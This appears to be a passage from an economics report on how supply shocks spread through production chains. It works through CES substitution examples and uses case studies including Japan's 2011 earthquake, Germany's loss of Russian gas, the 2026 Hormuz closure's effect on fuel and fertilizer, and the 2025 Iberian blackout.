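*short-run loss ≤ percentage fall in the input × value of all final goods that use it, directly or indirectly*

The paper's main example is computer chips, a market of about $500 billion a year. If chipmakers become 5% less productive, the long-run cost under Hulten's theorem is about 5% of $500 billion, or $25 billion. But about $5 trillion worth of final goods contain chips. In the short run, a 5% shortfall in chips stops production of 5% of those goods, worth $250 billion, which is ten times as much. The short-run loss doesn't depend on the chip's price, so a missing six-cent part can hold up a car just as a missing engine can.

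The loss reaches the ceiling if the shock hits every producer of the input and all makers of each good further down the chain use the same inputs, so nobody can switch to another supplier or method. In a chain without loops, the loss also reaches the ceiling if every route from the raw materials to the affected goods runs through the producers that failed. The loss is usually smaller if customers buy from several suppliers and only some of them fail, or if some manufacturers use another method.

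Some essential goods fit these conditions much better than others. Amoxicillin comes close to meeting them because so few plants make its core ingredient. Cement is far from meeting them because it has many plants and idle capacity. The conditions also show why claim A relies so heavily on companies automating in similar ways. If many plants share a component, a program or a supplier, they can all stop at once. This is called a common-cause failure, and it can shut down a whole industry instead of one producer, leaving buyers with no rival supplier.

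Even so, the ceiling can be far above the real loss. Elliott and Jackson leave out stocks, which delay the damage, and assume that each product needs its inputs in fixed proportions. That is true of cars and steering wheels, and of phosphoric acid, because chemistry fixes how much sulfuric acid the rock needs. But although food worth trillions of dollars depends on nitrogen fertilizer, a farmer who gets 5% less of it doesn't harvest 5% less wheat, as the steady yields of 2022 showed.

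Once prices can adjust, a scarce input goes to the buyers who value it most, even if workers can't yet move to other jobs. Elliott and Jackson call this period the medium run. In a chip shortage, for example, chips should go to cars rather than cheap toys. They contrast this with California's rolling blackouts in the summer of 2020, which cut off homes and businesses with little regard to how much they valued the power. This reallocation helps more when an input has varied uses. Oil has many, and some, like holiday flights, can wait. If an ingredient goes into only one drug, a higher price can't draw supplies away from other uses.

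If a sulfur producer suddenly makes 10% more, fertilizer output doesn't rise that month, because the fertilizer plant has no extra rock or ammonia to use with the sulfur. So when a company rushes to automate one stage of production, a failure reduces final output immediately, but the benefits of a success take longer to appear.

Longer supply chains are also more fragile. *Impact of capacity volatility and input substitutability on supply chain resilience* (Hur, Jang and colleagues, 2026) models firms whose capacity varies at random from day to day. If every level from zero to full is equally likely, one firm on its own produces half its maximum on average. Nine such firms in a row, with no stocks between them, average only a tenth, because the firm with the least capacity each day limits the whole chain. In the model, extra suppliers of the same input help, and in long chains steadier capacity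 helps more than higher average capacity. So a company that replaces a steady plant with one that makes more on average but stops more often could lower the output of the whole chain.

### How easily one input can replace another

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another, and a higher number means easier replacement. At an elasticity of 0.1, if gas becomes 10% more expensive relative to other inputs, firms use about 1% less gas relative to those inputs. At zero the recipe is fixed and firms don't change the proportions at all, just as a bicycle maker needs two wheels per bicycle whatever wheels cost.

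The usual formula for working out what this does to output is the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. With two inputs, E for the scarce one and X for everything else, it is

*Y = [a·E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)·X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))*

Y is output, σ is the elasticity, and a is E's share of spending before the disruption. All quantities start at 1, so E = 0.7 means a 30% cut in E.

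If the supply of an input with a 4% share, like electricity in Summers's example, falls by 30% while everything else stays the same, Hulten's theorem gives an output loss of 4% of 30%, or 1.2%. With an elasticity of substitution of 1, the formula gives output of 0.7^0.04, or 0.986 of its original level, a loss of 1.4%.

At an elasticity of 0.1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −9. Raising 0.7 to the power −9 gives 24.8, and 4% of that is 0.99. Adding 0.96 for everything else gives 1.95, and raising that to the power −1/9 gives 0.928, so output falls by about 7%. At an elasticity of zero, output equals the scarcer input, so it falls by the full 30%.

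The table gives the loss of output for other elasticities and other cuts, always for an input with a 4% share.

| Elasticity of substitution | Input falls 10% | Input falls 30% | Input falls 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.4% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 1.7% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 2.9% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 7.2% | 71% |
| 0 | 10% | 30% | 80% |

For a 10% cut, the elasticity hardly matters unless it is almost exactly zero, and Summers's imaginary economists would have been roughly right. For his 80% blackout it matters a great deal, and at any realistic value most of the economy's output is lost.

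The realistic elasticity depends on what is replacing what, and on how long people have had to adjust. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) drew on earlier estimates and used 0.9 for consumers switching between kinds of goods, 0.5 for firms switching between labor and materials, and 0.001 for firms switching between one industry's materials and another's. At 0.001, firms need materials from different industries in almost fixed proportions. According to Elliott and Jackson, studies that follow firms for a quarter after a disaster find that inputs can barely replace each other, while a study that follows them for a year finds that inputs can replace each other a little.

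Elliott and Jackson object to treating the short run as the same formula with a lower elasticity, as many economists do. If a pandemic closes an industry for three months, a model that treats it as an industry with three-quarters of its usual productivity would have it hire more people and make up much of the loss, even though nobody can go to work. The calculation above avoids this mistake because it fixes the quantity of the input, but it still assumes that prices move freely and that the remaining supply goes to its best use. At an elasticity of 0.1, the input's price would have to rise to about 17 times its previous level, relative to the price of output. Few governments would let the price of diesel or insulin rise that much, and if they hold it down without a good system of rationing, the loss moves back toward the bottom row of the table.

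### Why large losses do more than proportional harm

In the table, tripling the cut from 10% to 30% multiplies the loss by ten at an elasticity of 0.1. Baqaee and Farhi explain why, and their explanation also applies to economies with many industries. Hulten's theorem uses the input's share of spending, but that share changes when the input becomes scarce. If buyers can't easily do without it, its price rises by a larger percentage than its quantity falls, so they spend more on it in total. In the worked example, the share goes from 4% to about 51%. Each further ton lost then reduces production by more than the one before.

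Baqaee and Farhi tested this on the oil crises of the 1970s. World oil output fell about 13% below its trend between 1973 and 1980, and spending on crude oil rose from 1.8% of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6% in 1979. Multiplying the 13% fall by the 1972 share gives an estimated loss of 0.23% of world GDP. Multiplying it by the average of the two shares, 4.7%, gives 0.61%, nearly three times as much. Even 0.61% may seem low to people who remember the lines at filling stations, but Baqaee and Farhi point out that it leaves out the ways a recession can feed on itself.

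Electricity and Walmart each have sales of about 4% of US GDP, so under Hulten's theorem a small loss at either would do equal harm. A large loss of electricity would do more harm than a large loss at Walmart, because shoppers could go to another store but no other industry sells a replacement for electricity. In a model that Baqaee and Farhi fitted to US industries, a severe shock to oil and gas did more damage than an equally severe shock to any other industry, although several industries were larger.

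They also note that the loss is less than proportional when a single firm stops, because its customers can switch to a close rival, such as another ammonia producer. The loss becomes more than proportional when the whole industry fails. Multiplying the harm from a botched automation project at one company by the number of companies would therefore understate the harm from the same failure at every company in the industry.

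### Japan after the 2011 earthquake

After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, Japan's growth fell by more than the direct effect of the worst-hit area would explain. The four worst-hit prefectures produced 4.6% of Japan's output, and their growth was 2.2 percentage points lower in the following fiscal year than in the year before. That slowdown alone would have reduced national growth by about 0.1 percentage points, but national growth fell by about 0.43 points.

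Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) used a credit-reporting agency's records of the suppliers and customers of about half of all Japanese firms. They compared the sales of firms linked to firms in the disaster area with those of firms further away in the network. Sales grew 3.8 percentage points more slowly at firms with a supplier in the area and 3.1 points more slowly at firms with a customer there. Growth was also 2.8 points slower at customers of the first group and 2.1 points slower at suppliers of the second. These may be underestimates, because the more distant firms probably lost some sales too.

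Carvalho and colleagues then fitted a model to these results and estimated that the disaster cut national growth by 0.47 percentage points. In the model, the loss would have been 0.21 points if firms inside and outside the disaster area had not traded with each other, so supply chains more than doubled the damage. They acknowledge a rival explanation for some of the damage. The economists Schnell and Weinstein attribute industry's slow recovery to the large and lasting fall in energy output after the disaster.

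The result supports Elliott and Jackson's main point, that a shock can reduce output by several times what the size of the affected area suggests. It also shows that annual figures can greatly understate the early losses. Japan's industrial production fell by roughly 15% in March 2011 alone, and car plants far from the coast closed because they lacked parts. Firms then found other suppliers or waited for the old ones to reopen, and the loss over the full year was about half a percent of GDP. People can get by with a temporary shortage of cars, but with insulin or electricity, the first few weeks matter most.

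Computer simulations of supply chains often give much larger figures, and the results depend on which firms count as possible replacement suppliers. In *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026), Rolf, Inoue and Lang built a network of about 77,000 firms in the car industry. An older method treats any firm that shares a product with the failed supplier as a possible substitute, which gives the typical buyer about 31,000 candidates. When they allowed only firms that make something similar to the lost part as substitutes, the failure of a major supplier spread four to five times as far. The factor ranged from 1.2 to 18 under other assumptions, partly because they had to guess which products flowed along 94% of the links. They also cite an estimate for Hungary in which the failure of any one of 32 firms would cut the country's production by about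 23%. Such estimates are best read as upper limits on short-run losses.

### Germany and Russian gas

In 2021, Germany got 55% of its natural gas from Russia, and natural gas supplied about 27% of its energy. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Germans debated whether to stop buying Russian gas.

*What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022), published less than two weeks into the war, forecast that a complete stop of Russian energy imports would lower German GDP by 0.5 to 3% in the short run, compared with a fall of 4.5% in the pandemic year of 2020. Studies funded by trade unions and business associations put the loss at 6 to 12%. The head of an industry-funded institute warned of up to three million more unemployed, and the chief executive of the chemical company BASF asked, "Do we knowingly want to destroy our entire economy?" Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that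 it was irresponsible to rely on such mathematical models. The pessimists mainly argued that losses would cascade, so that if the chemical plants stopped, everything made from chemicals would stop too, as in Elliott and Jackson's short-run case.

The German government kept buying Russian gas. Russia then cut the flow through its main pipeline to Germany to 40% of normal in June 2022 and about 20% later in the summer, and stopped it at the end of August.

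Germany's GDP grew by nearly 2% in 2022, despite shrinking by 0.4% in the last quarter of that year, and was about flat for most of 2023. The forecasts compared Germany without Russian gas to Germany with it, so these figures can't be compared with them directly. But a 12% loss would mean the economy had otherwise been on course to grow by around 12%, which nobody thinks it was.

*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) examines how this happened. Two of the three researchers had worked on the original forecast, so they were assessing their own work, though their figures are mostly official. Germany replaced much of the gas with imports from other countries. It also used about 20% less gas between July 2022 and March 2023 than in earlier years, with industry cutting its use by 26% and households by 17%. Output in chemicals, glass and other energy-intensive industries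 fell by as much as 20%, but industrial production as a whole barely fell, and the researchers found no sign of a serious cascade. Manufacturers who could no longer buy a gas-intensive product at home bought it abroad. In early 2023, BASF decided to close one of its two ammonia plants at Ludwigshafen.

They conclude that, in general, even a little substitution greatly reduces the loss of output. If gas and other inputs could not replace each other at all, a 20% cut in gas would lower output by 20%. They calculate that with an elasticity of substitution of only 0.05, the same cut would lower output by 2.7%, because gas is such a small part of total costs.

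The size of the cut matters as much as the elasticity. The CES formula reproduces their 2.7% if gas starts out at 1% of spending. With the same share and elasticity, a 30% cut would lower output by about 11%, close to what the most pessimistic studies predicted. At an elasticity of 0.1, a 30% cut would lower output by only about 2%. So the optimists were right about Germany partly because people adapted more easily than the pessimists expected, and partly because imports kept the cut to 20%.

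Critics think several things flatter the case:

- **The winter was mild.** Warm weather saves heating gas without anyone adapting. This explains less than it seems to, since one estimate that Moll and colleagues cite puts gas use in the second half of 2022 at 23% below normal after adjusting for temperature. It leaves open how the country would have coped with a bitter January.

- **Russian gas kept coming until the summer.** Skeptics say that the extra months filled the storage that got Germany through. Moll and colleagues answer that storage was still about 65% full at the end of the winter, and that it would have been about 25% full if the gas had stopped at the end of March. They assume the same consumption in both cases. A reserve of 25% is real, though it is thinner than it sounds, because storage sites release gas more slowly as they empty.

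- **Germany could buy elsewhere.** It brought in liquefied gas through Dutch, Belgian and French terminals, and from December 2022 through new ones of its own. Some of that gas was available because China, still under Covid restrictions, bought less than usual. Some of it would otherwise have gone to poorer countries such as Pakistan and Bangladesh, which couldn't match European prices and had to cut power to their customers.

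- **The state paid.** The government set aside up to €200 billion to cushion households and firms, which kept spending up and left part of the bill for later taxpayers. GDP also misses much of what people lost. German real wages fell by about 4% in 2022, largely because energy and food cost more. That is a loss of purchasing power, not a shortage.

The form of the subsidy probably mattered more than the amount. According to Brookings' *The power of substitution* (2023), a summary of the study, Germany paid lump sums based on past gas use, so people still saved the full price of any gas they didn't burn. A price cap would have removed that reason to save. Hassan (2023), in *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, agreed that the forecasters had been right. But he stressed that their method depends on prices still giving people a reason to adapt, and that there are plenty of examples of governments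 doing worse.

But good policy could not have replaced the imports. Germany lost one supplier and bought from others. If every ammonia producer or refinery lost output in the same month, countries could still outbid one another, but the world would have to make do with less. That is closer to what happened to oil and fertilizer in 2026.

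## What did the 2026 closure of the Strait of Hormuz do to fuel and fertilizer?

The Strait of Hormuz, a narrow channel between Iran and Oman, is the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Before 2026, tankers carried about 20 million barrels of oil a day through it, nearly a fifth of what the world used. About a third of the fertilizer shipped by sea also passed through it. A war has kept the strait partly or fully closed for most of the time since March 2026.

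Automation and cash transfers played no part in the closure, so it can't confirm claim A or claim B. It does test a premise both claims depend on, that these supply chains break quickly and recover slowly.

### Two closures and a partial recovery

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. Iran's Revolutionary Guard closed the strait on March 2, and a day later no ships seemed to be moving through it, according to Aris (2026), in *Strait of Hormuz closure to impact global fertiliser markets*. Exporters began to run out of places to store oil and had to shut down wells. By April, Gulf countries were producing 14.4 million barrels a day less than before the war, according to the May edition of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026). (The IEA is the International Energy Agency.)

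In mid-June the United States and Iran agreed on a ceasefire, and ships began to leave the Gulf. Fertilizer cargoes were moving again by June 26, according to Maritime Logistics Professional's *Fertilizer Exports Ramp Up Through Strait of Hormuz* (2026). At the start of July, Gulf exporters were loading 20 million barrels of oil a day, compared with about 25 million before the war. These totals include oil piped to ports outside the strait. Then the ceasefire collapsed, attacks on tankers resumed, and loadings fell to about 12 million barrels a day later that month, according to the IEA's August edition.

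The second recovery came without a ceasefire. BNN Bloomberg's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026) describes tankers crossing with their tracking signals switched off to avoid attack. By October, 11.8 million barrels a day were passing through the strait (Waters, *IEA suggests oil market is straightening out*), and total Gulf exports were 26% below their pre-war level.

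These "dark" crossings make recent reports hard to interpret. On December 3, EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reported that visible traffic had fallen to 6% of its prewar average of 138 ships a day. The same outlet carried an estimate by the analyst Rory Johnston that 10 to 12 million barrels of oil a day were still getting through, more than half the prewar flow. Tanker traffic rose in November, according to gCaptain's *Hormuz Tanker Traffic Rises This Month Even as Attacks Increase* (2026). But attackers struck commercial ships 33 times that month, and US forces were blockading Iran's crude exports. The recovery depends on crews willing to take the risk, and it could reverse as quickly as it did in July.

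Oil prices rose and fell with each turn in the crisis. North Sea Dated, a benchmark for physical cargoes of crude, cost about $71 a barrel before the war and reached $144 in April. At the end of June it was back at about $71. It reached $136 on October 8 and was about $93 in mid-November.

### How the world managed with less oil

World oil supply fell 12%, from about 108 million barrels a day in February to 95 million in April. From March to September it averaged 8 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Global oil market expected to return to surplus in Q4* (2026), which summarizes the IEA's November figures. The shortfall over those months totaled about 1.7 billion barrels, or some 17 days of world use. By October the gap had narrowed to 2.9 million barrels a day.

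The IEA's figures allow a rough account of how the world covered the 8 million:

| How the world covered the gap | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| People and firms used less than a year earlier (April to September) | 4.4 |
| Owners of stocks ran them down | 2.4 |
| Oil that had gone into storage in 2025 went to users instead | about 1.2 |

More than half of the adjustment came from people using less oil. Demand was 5 million barrels a day below the previous year's level in the second quarter and 3.8 million below it in the third. The largest drop was probably in May, at 5.8 million barrels a day, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA revises down 2026 oil demand forecast*. Crude cost about 70% more in April than before the war, and people used about 5% less oil in the second quarter. This implies a price elasticity of demand of a little under 0.1, which is as low as the values economists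 use for the first months of a disruption. Part of the drop, though, came from plants that couldn't get feedstock.

By May, the steepest cuts were in petrochemicals, where plants were running short of feedstock, and in aviation, where the price of jet fuel had nearly tripled. Refiners also bought less crude, and China's seaborne imports fell by 3.6 million barrels a day between February and April. Exporters around the Atlantic, including the United States and Brazil, shipped 3.5 million barrels a day more, mostly to Asia.

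Oil stocks mattered less than people often assume, but they mattered most at the start. In March, IEA members agreed to release a record volume from their emergency reserves. The world drew about 4 million barrels a day from storage in March and April. By the end of September, the stocks the IEA can observe had fallen by 509 million barrels, or about 6%.

That is more than it sounds, because much of the rest could not be used. Pipelines and tanks need a minimum fill, oil on tankers is in transit, and governments keep some of their reserves for a worse emergency. The world had entered the war unusually well stocked after a year of surplus, so even in July, after five months of withdrawals, total stocks had only fallen back to their April 2025 level. Stocks on land are now at their lowest since at least 2016, according to Financial News' *IEA says oil supply overtakes demand as North Sea Dated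 falls 32%* (2026), and they were still falling in October, while the amount of oil at sea rose.

Crude production recovered quickly once ships could leave. Iraq's output fell from 4.2 million barrels a day before the war to 1.35 million in April, and by October it was 4.6 million, the highest since 2019. Saudi Arabia's output rose from 7 million to 10 million over the same six months. Most wells and pipelines were idle rather than damaged, so producers could restart them within weeks.

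The IEA's own forecasts were less reliable. In May it expected world demand to fall by 0.4 million barrels a day in 2026, assuming ships would gradually return from June. By November it expected a fall of 2.7 million. In October it expected supply to fall short of demand until the end of the year, but a month later it forecast a surplus for the fourth quarter. These errors came mostly from the war, which nobody could forecast, but they show how little warning governments had of each change.

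### Why diesel stayed scarce after crude came back

In mid-November crude cost 31% more than before the war, while diesel in Europe cost 77% more, at close to $180 a barrel. The gap between the two prices, which pays for refining, had grown from about $31 a barrel to about $87.

Rerouting tankers can't make up for lost refining capacity. Iran's retaliatory strikes damaged refineries in the Gulf, according to The Straits Times' *Diesel supplies to remain ‘tight’ into 2027* (2026), and in October the region's exports of refined products and liquefied petroleum gas were still about half their pre-war level. Russia, another large diesel exporter, was losing refineries to attacks in its war with Ukraine. It exported the crude that its damaged refineries couldn't process, so the attacks increased the supply of crude while reducing the supply of diesel.

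Refiners elsewhere couldn't fill the gap. In April they were processing about 5 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, partly because they couldn't get enough crude. This eased pressure on crude prices but reduced diesel output. In July refiners were still almost 5 million barrels a day below the previous year's level. Russia, the Middle East and Asia together exported 1.3 million fewer barrels of diesel a day than a year earlier, a drop equal to about a fifth of all diesel traded by sea.

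Wholesalers had been running down their stocks, so diesel prices did not reach records in Europe and the United States until the weeks before mid-October, more than seven months after the strait first closed. Many governments responded by cutting fuel taxes or paying subsidies, which helped drivers but also weakened their incentive to use less fuel.

The remaining emergency oil will help only a little with diesel. IEA members plan to release another 71 million barrels by the end of February 2027, but only 15 million of those are diesel. That diesel would cover about 12 days of the export shortfall measured in July.

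How soon stocks recover depends on the product. The IEA forecast in November that supply would exceed demand by 1.7 million barrels a day in the fourth quarter of 2026 and by 3.8 million in 2027. At those rates, total oil stocks would return to their pre-war level around April 2027. In August the agency had suggested mid-2027, according to Argus. In October it expected refineries to produce a diesel surplus in the first quarter of 2027, but not enough to replace the stocks already used, so diesel supplies would remain tight "well into 2027". These dates all assume that Gulf exports keep recovering.

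### Urea doubled in price, then fell back

Arita, Wang and Glauber calculate in *How fertilizer policies could exacerbate Hormuz price shocks* that the closure cut off about 21 million tonnes a year of urea export capacity, roughly 40% of the world's urea exports. The closure also cut off about 4 million tonnes a year of diammonium phosphate (DAP). By April, the world price of urea had roughly doubled and the price of DAP had risen about 35%.

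That month, the economic model in *Fertilizer Price Projections Under Strait of Hormuz Disruption Scenarios* (Arita, Wang and colleagues, 2026) projected that the price of urea would keep rising. In its central scenario, in which ships return slowly, the price at New Orleans would peak in July at $784 a short ton (about $864 a tonne). Prices would stay above their pre-war level until at least early 2028.

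Urea prices peaked in April. At the end of July the main Middle Eastern price was $450 a tonne, half of its April peak, according to IFDC (2026), an organization that works on fertilizer supply for farmers in poorer countries. By the end of August urea was near $409, according to Clarksen (2026), in *Fertilizer market enters autumn with urea steady, phosphate tight*. Freight to New Orleans would add far less than $400 a tonne to these prices. In September, IFPRI's *How are fertilizer markets coping with the continued closure of the Strait* (2026) described nitrogen prices as returning to pre-war levels, although the strait had been largely shut for more than two months.

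Part of the explanation is extra supply. Some cargoes got out during the June reopening, and China approved some urea exports, which it had restricted in earlier years to hold down its farmers' costs.

Farmers also bought less. They may have cut their nitrogen use by around 5% worldwide, according to an estimate by the brokerage StoneX reported in UkrAgroConsult's *Global nitrogen fertilizer prices fall 1.5 times amid weak demand*. If that holds for a full year, the cut is about 5 million tonnes of nitrogen, the amount in 12 million tonnes of urea. In the months the strait was shut, up to the end of September, the Gulf would normally have exported about 11 million tonnes of urea. The two figures may be close partly by chance, but they suggest that farmers absorbed much of the loss by using less fertilizer. Máximo Torero, the chief economist of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO),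 warned for this reason that falling prices were not necessarily good news.

### The sulfur bottleneck

Phosphate prices rose sharply between March and May and then stayed near record levels because producers lacked sulfur for treating phosphate rock. The Mosaic Company, a large American producer, needs 4 tonnes of sulfur for every 10 tonnes of fertilizer, according to S&P Global. At the average US sulfur price in 2025, $180 a tonne, the sulfur needed for a tonne of diammonium phosphate (DAP) costs $72. At $800, which S&P Global (2026) reported as possible in March, it would cost $320.

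The price of sulfur more than doubled between the end of February and August, according to S&P Global's *Sulfur scramble* (2026). Sulfur made up about 65% of some fertilizer producers' cash costs, compared with 10 to 20% in the past, according to IFDC. Mosaic withdrew its production forecast in May, slowed its plants in Florida and Louisiana, and later temporarily shut down some production. Producers in Morocco and Saudi Arabia also cut output, according to Feed Planet's *Global fertilizer markets move from supply shock to gradual rebalancing*.

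Sulfur stayed scarce for several reasons that did not apply to urea:

- **Nobody could decide to make more of it.** Sulfur is a byproduct, so the cut in refining that made diesel scarce also cut the supply of sulfur.

- **Other buyers could pay more.** Mining companies use sulfuric acid to extract copper and nickel from ore, and IFDC describes the metals industry as having deeper pockets than fertilizer makers.

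- **Another big exporter withheld its supply.** Russia banned sulfur exports and extended the ban through 2026 to protect its own fertilizer industry, and sulfur from Kazakhstan had trouble getting through Russia.

Reopening the strait did not quickly solve the sulfur problem. While it was open, 70% of the sulfur that had been stuck in the Gulf got out, according to AgWeb's *Strait Of Hormuz Is Open*. But Clayton's *Fertilizer Concerns Remain Over Strait* (2026) reported that Ben Pratt, a Mosaic executive, predicted in June that the problem would last for months after any reopening. It did, although the second closure makes it hard to say how long it would have lasted otherwise.

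### Export bans and subsidies

Governments outside the Gulf could make the shock larger or smaller. Arita, Wang and Glauber estimated how much with a model of the fertilizer trade. Their baseline assumes that Gulf trade returns to half of normal by August 2026 and that China, Russia, Egypt and Indonesia keep their 2024 export limits. The table shows price changes from that baseline.

| Policy | Urea, per tonne | DAP, per tonne |
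|---|---|---|
| Exporters hold back 1 million tonnes of each | +$29 | +$68 |
| Exporters hold back 3.5 million tonnes of urea and 2.8 million of DAP | +$134 | +$224 |
| South America and Southeast Asia add new subsidies | up to +$55 | +$19 |
| India caps its subsidies at the 2022–23 level | 1 to 2% lower | –$21 |

In the model, holding back 3.5 times as much urea makes the price increase more than 4.5 times as large. Economists find the same pattern for large losses generally, with harm growing faster than the size of the loss. If exporters instead relax their limits, 6.1 million more tonnes of urea reach the market in the model, most of it from China, and the price drops below its pre-war level by early 2027.

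In the model, extending subsidies to more countries has a smaller effect than removing tonnes from the market, because many farmers already don't face the world price. India buys almost a fifth of the world's imported urea and fixes the price its farmers pay, so its purchases barely respond when the world price rises. But when more countries subsidize their farmers, those without subsidies have to cut back more.

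Government policies in 2026 fit the model's main result. China allowed some urea exports and Russia raised its fertilizer export quota, and nitrogen got cheaper. Phosphate stayed expensive as China limited phosphate exports and Russia banned sulfur exports. These policies were not the only cause in either case, but they help explain why the prices of two fertilizers from the same region moved so differently.

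### Who couldn't buy, and who couldn't afford to

World Fertilizer's *Access, not cost, will define fertilizer markets after Hormuz* argues that for most of the past decade, buyers could get fertilizer if they had the money, but after the closure it also had to be able to reach them. This is true of only some buyers.

India came closest to a shortage in the strict sense. S&P Global reported in March that India faced "acute" shortages of urea and ammonia. The country relied heavily on the Gulf for urea and for the gas it uses to make its own. Because the Indian government fixes the retail price of urea, a shortfall leads to empty shelves and queues rather than higher prices.

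Brazil and most of Southeast Asia don't shield their farmers in this way. Fertilizer was available there to anyone who could pay, and according to Arita, Wang and Glauber, these unsubsidized importers make most of the cuts when world supply shrinks. Farmers were worse off than in 2022, when grain prices were high along with fertilizer prices, because in 2026 their costs rose without a matching rise in income.

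African farmers were probably the least able to adjust, because they have little fertilizer to spare and many can't borrow to cover a higher price. IFDC's *Fertilizer Crisis Response Bulletin #26* (2026) describes how high prices, late deliveries and uncertainty can lead farmers to use less fertilizer even without an absolute shortage. The problem is mostly that farmers can afford less, so cash would have helped them, but with world supply fixed for the season, it would also have left less fertilizer for farmers elsewhere.

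American farmers faced higher fertilizer prices and limited availability just as they were deciding what to plant, according to NPR's *How a fertilizer shortage caused by the Iran war could affect...* (2026). American shoppers were unlikely to notice much, because fertilizer is a small part of retail food prices.

Sulfur is harder to classify. Some phosphate makers couldn't get it because ships couldn't sail or because Russia wouldn't sell. Others could have bought it but stopped production because the price would have made their fertilizer unprofitable. The result was the same for farmers who wanted phosphate, but lifting an export ban would help the first group of producers, while the second would need cheaper sulfur or higher fertilizer prices.

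The world fuel market kept working, and anyone willing to pay enough could generally buy crude. Airlines and petrochemical plants cut back, and people drove less because it cost more. Petrochemical plants were the clearest exception to the market working, because many had been built around feedstock from the Gulf.

### Harvests

The effect on harvests is still mostly a forecast, because any loss will show only when farmers bring in the crop. FAO warned in the summer that a lack of fertilizer could reduce yields and tighten food supplies through late 2026 and into 2027.

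If farmers cut nitrogen by 5%, world grain yields would probably fall by less than 2%, because each extra kilogram adds less to the crop than the one before. Weather often changes yields by that much from year to year. Some farmers could lose much more than the average, however. A cut of a few percent in Iowa has almost no effect on yields, but an African farmer who skips fertilizer altogether may lose much of a crop.

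The effect will also be hard to measure because a strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific that disrupts rainfall, developed during 2026 and can damage the same harvests. In September, AMIS (2026), an information service on grain markets, linked movements in crop prices to reduced exports from Russia and Ukraine, doubts about US corn yields, Chinese soybean purchases and tight rice supplies before the harvest. Grain stocks also provide a buffer, so a world food shortage is not inevitable. But Rahman (2026), in *Middle East fertiliser exports decline by 70% as Iran war disrupts supplies*, reported at the end of October that analysts were still warning of smaller harvests and higher food prices.

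### What carries over to automation

The war cut off every plant in the Gulf from its route to market at the same time, but American oil producers, Chinese urea plants and Russian fertilizer makers kept running, and importers turned to them. If one shared cause stopped plants on several continents, the loss could be smaller in tonnes than the loss from the Hormuz closure and still be harder to cope with, because importers would have fewer other suppliers.

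The size of the shock is evidence against this. It took a war to remove 12% of the world's oil and 40% of its traded urea. World oil consumption then fell by about 4%, which caused great hardship for some people, but most economies kept functioning. A botched changeover at one company, or resignations at a few plants, would be tiny by comparison. Both claims require a failure that spreads across much of an industry.

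The speed of recovery depended on whether equipment was idle or damaged. Iraq more than tripled its output in six months because its wells were only idle, while damaged refineries will keep diesel supplies tight into 2027. A plant that stops because its new software fails is more like an idle well, as long as it shuts down safely and people who know how to run it are still available. If the company has let them go, or if the failure wrecks a compressor, the plant is more like a damaged refinery. If workers quit because of a transfer, the plant is still intact, and employers can try to win them back with higher pay.

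The war also shows how long a government might have to react. Ships stopped within days, but stocks and lower demand spread the effect on fuel users over months. A government that saw oil workers leaving would probably have time to change course. It would have less time with fertilizer, because a delay of a few weeks can make farmers miss a season.

But the government would have to watch more than the prices of major commodities. Urea was close to its normal price in September and crude was falling in November, but sulfur, which gets little attention outside the industry, was still limiting phosphate supplies, and diesel was still short because of refinery problems that cheaper crude could not fix. A botched changeover would probably also do its lasting damage to the supply of some cheap byproduct or to an intermediate step, so an official who tracked only finished goods would find out late.

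## How fast have medicines, electricity and concrete run short, and how fast did they return?

After the Strait of Hormuz closed, stored oil spread the effect on fuel users over months. Grids store very little electricity, so a failure can cut off every customer within a minute. Medicines usually take weeks to run short and far longer to return. Concrete deliveries can stop in a day, but usually only in one area, and the harm builds slowly.

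### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their power. The collapse took 24 seconds, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators. In the first 20 seconds, three groups of power plants disconnected, most of them solar or wind. Together they had been producing about 2,000 megawatts, or 8% of the 25,638 megawatts Spain was using (Digital Substation, 2026). Four seconds later, the main lines to France and Morocco disconnected too.

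The cause was high voltage. Lightly loaded power lines raise the voltage, and operators lower it with equipment, including many generators, that absorbs reactive power. This is power that flows back and forth between the lines and the equipment without doing any work. When the voltage rose too far, some plants disconnected automatically to prevent damage. That left less equipment absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected.

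The panel found no single root cause. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt network, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room before plants disconnected. Many renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. Some conventional plants did less to control voltage than the rules required, and many plants had protection settings that didn't match the rules. Operators also had to switch the large devices for lowering the voltage by hand. At 12:32 only about 58% of that capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest.

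An automatic defense system cut off some customers. That helps when a grid has too little generation, but it couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

This case is relevant to claim A because many separately owned plants failed together without sharing a supplier or a program. They were all connected to the same grid and reacted to the same voltage. Automatic disconnections spread the failure, but faster automatic voltage control might have prevented it.

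Power came back fairly quickly because most of the equipment was intact. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so engineers have to restart a dead grid in sections, using stations that can start alone or power from a neighboring country. Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, had brought power from France to its first substation by 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse. By 5 p.m. parts of ten Spanish regions had electricity, and by 7 a.m. the next day the company was meeting 99.95% of demand. Digital Substation puts the restoration time at 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. Restoring power after other large European blackouts took between two hours (2006) and 18 hours (2003), according to *SPARC* (2026), a study of how blackouts affect data centers.

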